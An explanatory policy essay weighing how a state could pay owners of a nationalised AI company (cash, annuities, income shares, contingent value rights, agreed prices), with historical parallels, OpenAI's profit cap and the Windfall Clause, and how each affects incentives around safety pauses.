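A government that took over an AI developer could pay the owners a fixed sum, or tie part of the payment to how the business did afterwards. A fixed sum would give the former owners no reason to press for the release of dangerous technology, but the public would have to keep paying even if the government shut the technology down.

### Five ways to pay for a $1.4 trillion company

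The table applies five forms of payment to a hypothetical company valued at $1.4 trillion, close to investors' valuation of Anthropic when it sold shares in November 2026. The figures are illustrative and based on a government borrowing rate of 4.5 per cent.

| Form of payment | What the state pays, and when | Who bears the risk of a wrong valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | $1.4 trillion at once, which costs $63 billion a year in interest | The state if the price is too high, the former owners if it is too low |
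| Annuity on East India terms | $73.5 billion a year, with $233 billion set aside at the start and $1.4 trillion due if the state redeems after forty years | As with cash, but the former owners also bear the risk of inflation |
| Hudson's Bay terms | $210 billion at once, then a twentieth of a defined income for fifty years | Mostly the former owners |
| Tradable right | $700 billion at once, then about $2.2 trillion after ten years if the business meets a target | Both sides |
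| Price agreed years in advance | $1.4 trillion at the takeover, whatever the company is then worth | The former owners if the value has risen, the state if it has fallen and the state must still buy |

### Cash or a fixed annuity

Cash is the quickest way to end the owners' claim. The $63 billion a year covers only the interest, however, and repaying the loan over forty years would raise the yearly cost to about $76 billion. The assumed interest rate is also lower than the 5.403 per cent yield on 30-year US government bonds on 3 December 2026, according to *US Treasury yields fall as 10-year stays above 5%* (More, 2026). At 5.4 per cent, the interest alone would be $75.6 billion a year, and selling so much new debt could push the rate higher.

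The main danger of paying cash is that the price may depend on the share price on a single day. By CNA's figures, Anthropic's shares rose 65 per cent in the eight days to 3 December. A government that bought the company after such a rise would pay $1.4 trillion for a company the market had valued at about $850 billion eight days earlier.

An annuity on East India terms would pay 5.25 per cent of the redemption price every year. If the state redeemed it after forty years, the former owners would have received $2.94 trillion in yearly payments and $1.4 trillion at the end. At an interest rate of 4.5 per cent, those payments are worth about $1.59 trillion today, so the state would overpay by about $190 billion compared with paying $1.4 trillion in cash now. At 5.4 per cent, they are worth about $1.37 trillion, slightly less than the cash payment.

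Inflation could hurt the former owners much more. If prices rose by 3 per cent a year, the last payment of $73.5 billion would buy what $22.5 billion buys today. The government could raise the payments in line with prices, but then taxpayers would bear the risk of inflation.

The security fund would start at $233 billion, one-sixth of the redemption price, the same share as in 1834. The government might take most of this from the company itself, since Anthropic had more than $200 billion in cash and short-term investments after its share sale, but money put into the fund could not also pay for computing. At 4.5 per cent the fund would grow to about $1.36 trillion in forty years, nearly the whole redemption price, whereas the East India fund fell well short. But if the fund held the government's own bonds, it would do little to protect the former owners, because they would still depend on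 the same government to pay them.

Public support for a forty-year annuity may also end before the payments do. AI models can lose most of their value within months, so taxpayers could spend decades paying for technology that nobody uses any more. A later legislature might then tax the payments heavily or try to cancel them.

### A share of later income

The Hudson's Bay Company received £300,000 and a twentieth of the farmland. The payment was 15 per cent of the £2 million at which financiers had reissued its stock. The equivalent for the imaginary company would be $210 billion at once and a twentieth of some defined income for fifty years. This appeals to the state because it pays little until the income arrives.

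For the whole package to be worth $1.4 trillion, the one-twentieth share of income would have to be worth $1.19 trillion today, which requires income averaging about $1.2 trillion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was running at roughly $70 billion a year. A twentieth of that is $3.5 billion, and fifty such annual payments are worth about $69 billion today. If income never grew, the whole package would give the owners about a fifth of what their company was worth.

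The historical terms were less harsh than this because the Hudson's Bay Company kept its fur trade and gave up only its territory. AI owners who lost their entire business would need a much larger share of its income. Alternatively, the state could take only the company's most capable models and leave its other products in private hands.

Later income is also harder to measure than farmland. Surveyors could mark out a twentieth of a township, but a government could reduce an AI company's revenue by letting its own agencies use the models for free. If the payment depended on profit, officials could lower the payment by charging more research costs to the business. Britain and the Royal Niger Company had similar trouble over their mineral royalties. A workable contract would have to value the government's own use at market prices and let an outside auditor check the accounts.

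### A right that pays if the business succeeds

Instead of sharing income every year, the state could give the owners a right to one large payment if the business achieves a stated result by a deadline. This security, often called a contingent value right, is tradable, so an owner who needs money soon could sell it to somebody willing to wait.

Suppose the state pays half the price, $700 billion, in cash, and the other half in rights to a payment in ten years if the business meets a revenue target. If the business has a 50 per cent chance of meeting the target, the payment must be about $2.2 trillion for the rights to be worth $700 billion today, because half the time they pay nothing and the payment is ten years away. The owners end up with either $700 billion or $2.9 trillion in total. The state owes the $2.2 trillion only if the business has done well, which is also when the state can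 best afford to pay.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, holds a private version of such a right. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation will receive more shares if the company's share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years, and the number grows with the price. When the Foundation received this right in October 2025, its 26 per cent stake was worth about $130 billion, which put the whole company at about $500 billion. A tenfold rise in the share price, or about 16.6 per cent a year, would take the company's value to about $5 trillion, or more if OpenAI issues new shares in the meantime.

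The sliding scale is sensible because it gives both sides less to gain from manipulating the last few billion dollars of revenue. If a state instead owed $2.2 trillion once revenue reached $500 billion, it would save a fortune by keeping revenue at $499 billion, and the holders would suspect it of doing so even if it had slowed down for good reasons.

The payment could depend on a technical achievement instead of revenue, but such an achievement can be hard to define. A contract between OpenAI and Microsoft included a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work, and a process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it. In February 2026 the companies said that neither had changed. Two months later they agreed that OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up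 to a fixed total. Willison (2026) compared the two statements and concluded that the AGI clause was dead. Microsoft (2026) announced that its licence to OpenAI's models would run through 2032. Two companies that knew the technology well had therefore chosen dates and a cap over a test for AGI.

### Who would gain from a faster release?

A revenue target is easier to check than a technical one, but it rewards people for selling a product that may be dangerous. Suppose the state-owned business earns $100 billion a year after running costs, and officials want to pause it for a year to investigate a safety problem. If the former owners receive 5% of that income, the pause costs them $5 billion. They would have reason to lobby against it, or to sue, claiming that the government had broken its promise to run the business properly. Some of them might be the founders and researchers whom officials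 rely on to judge how serious the problem is.

The Treasury would lose the other $95 billion. That loss would be hardest to absorb if it had borrowed to make the first payment, or had promised the former owners a minimum income and was counting on sales to cover it. A state in that position has a reason to release models quickly, even if nobody lobbies it.

A fixed annuity removes the former owners' reason to hurry. The East India Company closed its whole trading business after 1833, but its shareholders kept receiving the same dividend. In the AI example, the former owners would lose nothing during the pause, but the Treasury would lose the full $100 billion and still owe $73.5 billion. Officials who had promised voters that AI income would pay for the annuity would then face even more pressure to resume sales. If the government closed the business permanently on the first day, it would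 have spent about $1.4 trillion on safety alone.

Private ownership creates similar pressure. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that Anthropic's computing commitments, most of which it can't cancel, and its quarterly forecasts to shareholders create "a powerful incentive against any pause". A takeover would end the forecasts but not necessarily the commitments.

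A government that shares in the revenue from a technology it restricts has the same conflict of interest as one that owns shares in the companies it regulates. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, notes that Washington has already tried taking a share of revenue from chip exports. He wants a separate public fund to hold any stake, with limited or no voting rights, so that the ministry regulating AI doesn't also manage the investment. This would protect individual regulators from some pressure, but the government's budget would still depend on the income.

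A contract could weaken the former owners' incentive to oppose safety pauses without removing it. If officials pause a model, the contract could extend the deadline on a tradable right by the length of the pause. A one-year pause would then reduce the right's value by about 4 per cent, if the business could still meet its target. With a fixed deadline, the same pause might make the right worthless.

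A permanent shutdown is harder to provide for. If the state guarantees a large minimum payment, it may be paying for revenue from a product it could have banned without compensation, but without any guarantee the former owners have a strong reason to fight the shutdown. One answer is to pay a fixed sum for data centres, cash and other property that would keep its value, and to make only the payment for future models contingent. The former owners would then lose money from a justified shutdown, but probably no more than if they still owned the company.

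Keeping staff is a separate problem, because a fixed annuity would pay researchers who own shares whether they stayed or left. A share of revenue would encourage them to stay, but also to rush their work. The state could instead pay them for staying a certain number of years, with no bonus for sales.

### OpenAI's cap and the windfall clause

A government and a developer could agree on terms long before either wanted a takeover. No such agreement exists, but there have been attempts to limit AI profits in advance.

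OpenAI (2019) set up a "capped-profit" company to raise money for computing and staff. Its first investors could receive up to 100 times their investment, and anything above that would go to OpenAI's nonprofit. OpenAI negotiated the cap separately with each investor and expected later caps to be lower. Investors also had to accept that the company's mission came before their returns. OpenAI said it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values to avoid a dangerous race, even if this meant paying investors little or nothing.

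The terms changed as the company grew. In 2021 Sam Altman said the cap was in "single digits", apparently for new investments, according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. The Economist reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would become about 620 times after ten years. *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans to retain nonprofit*, which quotes that report, estimates that the first investors would have reached their cap by the time OpenAI was worth $300 billion, if it had been worth $3 billion or less in 2019. This estimate ignores later share sales, which reduced those investors' stake and would have delayed their reaching the cap.

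OpenAI abolished the cap on investors' returns in its October 2025 reorganisation, which its board chair announced in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025). All shareholders now hold ordinary stock with no limit on its value. The nonprofit gave up its claim to everything above the caps in exchange for a 26 per cent stake and the right to further shares. Investors had pressed for the change, and SoftBank could have cut its planned investment from $30 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI had kept the old structure, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half the shares, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

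A windfall clause limits what a company keeps, unlike a cap, which limits what each investor can receive. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies promise in advance to donate part of any profit that amounts to a noticeable share of the world economy.

| Profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in that band that the company donates |
|---|---|
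| Up to 0.1 per cent | Nothing |
| 0.1 to 1 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 1 to 10 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Above 10 per cent | 50 per cent |

In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, and donates about $488 billion a year from then on. Assuming a 1 per cent chance of such profits, they put the expected cost in 2019 at about $650 million, although discounting at their stated rate of 10 per cent gives closer to $1 billion. Either sum is small enough for a large company to consider, because the company will probably never have to honour the pledge.

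If every competitor signs a windfall clause, each has less to gain from winning the race, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) shows with a mathematical model. But if only some sign, the rest can offer investors higher returns. *The Windfall Clause will shift investment to competitive non-signatory firms*, an excerpt from a longer report on the clause, calls this a valid concern, especially because the companies that signed would tend to be more public-spirited. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* objects that the clause would mainly benefit the managers of these companies and could make the race worse. That objection would have less force if the money went to a public fund that the managers did not control.

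### Would an agreed price survive?

The AI researcher Jan Leike thought a company would look for a way out of a windfall clause as soon as it had to pay. In *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause* (2020), he argued that a company with profits of $11 trillion a year could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the clause for one year. His figure is too high for the brackets above, which never take more than half the profit, but even a few hundred billion dollars would pay for a very determined legal effort. O'Keefe and colleagues also worried about evasion, and thought careful drafting could solve only part of the problem.

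*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* presents a more hopeful result. In its model, companies that pledge early still want to keep their pledges after they learn more about their competitors. But Leike's concern was about the company that wins the race and has to pay, which is a different situation from learning that a rival is strong.

A fixed takeover price would be too low if the company succeeded and too high if it failed. Suppose the company is worth $1.4 trillion today and will later be worth either $2.6 trillion or $200 billion, with equal probability. If the government has the right to buy it for $1.4 trillion but no duty to, it will buy only after a success. The owners then end up with either $1.4 trillion or $200 billion, an average of $800 billion. Signing therefore lowers the expected value of their holdings by $600 billion, and they would want roughly that much in return.

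If the government must pay $1.4 trillion for the company whether it turns out to be worth $2.6 trillion or $200 billion, the bargain is fair when the two sides sign it, but one of them will later badly want to escape. If the company was worth $2.6 trillion, its owners might develop their next model in a separate business that the agreement did not cover. If it was worth only $200 billion, legislators would still have to approve the full price, and many would refuse.

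The redemption price of the East India dividend lasted forty years, but it was the price of a fixed yearly payment, whose value changed only with interest rates and confidence in the Indian government. OpenAI's cap on investors' returns lasted six years and applied to an asset whose value rose enormously, and OpenAI had reserved the right to change how it carried out its plans. Under the 2019 rules, only board members with no financial stake could vote on conflicts between investors and the mission, but OpenAI still dropped the cap when it needed new money.

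A formula might last longer than a fixed sum. The government could agree to repay investors' original funding with 10 per cent interest, compounded annually, much as Britain repaid the Royal Niger Company's spending with interest. A $200 billion investment would return about $322 billion after five years. This protects investors from losing their money, but it works badly once the public can trade the shares. Someone who bought Anthropic stock from another investor at $121 had put nothing into the company, so a payment based on its original funding could leave them with a heavy loss.

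A price that independent valuers reset every three years would be fairer to later buyers. The owners could still lose a great deal if a breakthrough came just after a valuation, but the state could not hold them to a price set ten years earlier. Investors would accept either method most easily before the company became valuable. OpenAI's backers agreed in 2019 to cap their returns at 100 times their investment, when such a return seemed unlikely. Shareholders in a trillion-dollar company would expect the government to compensate them for any new limit.
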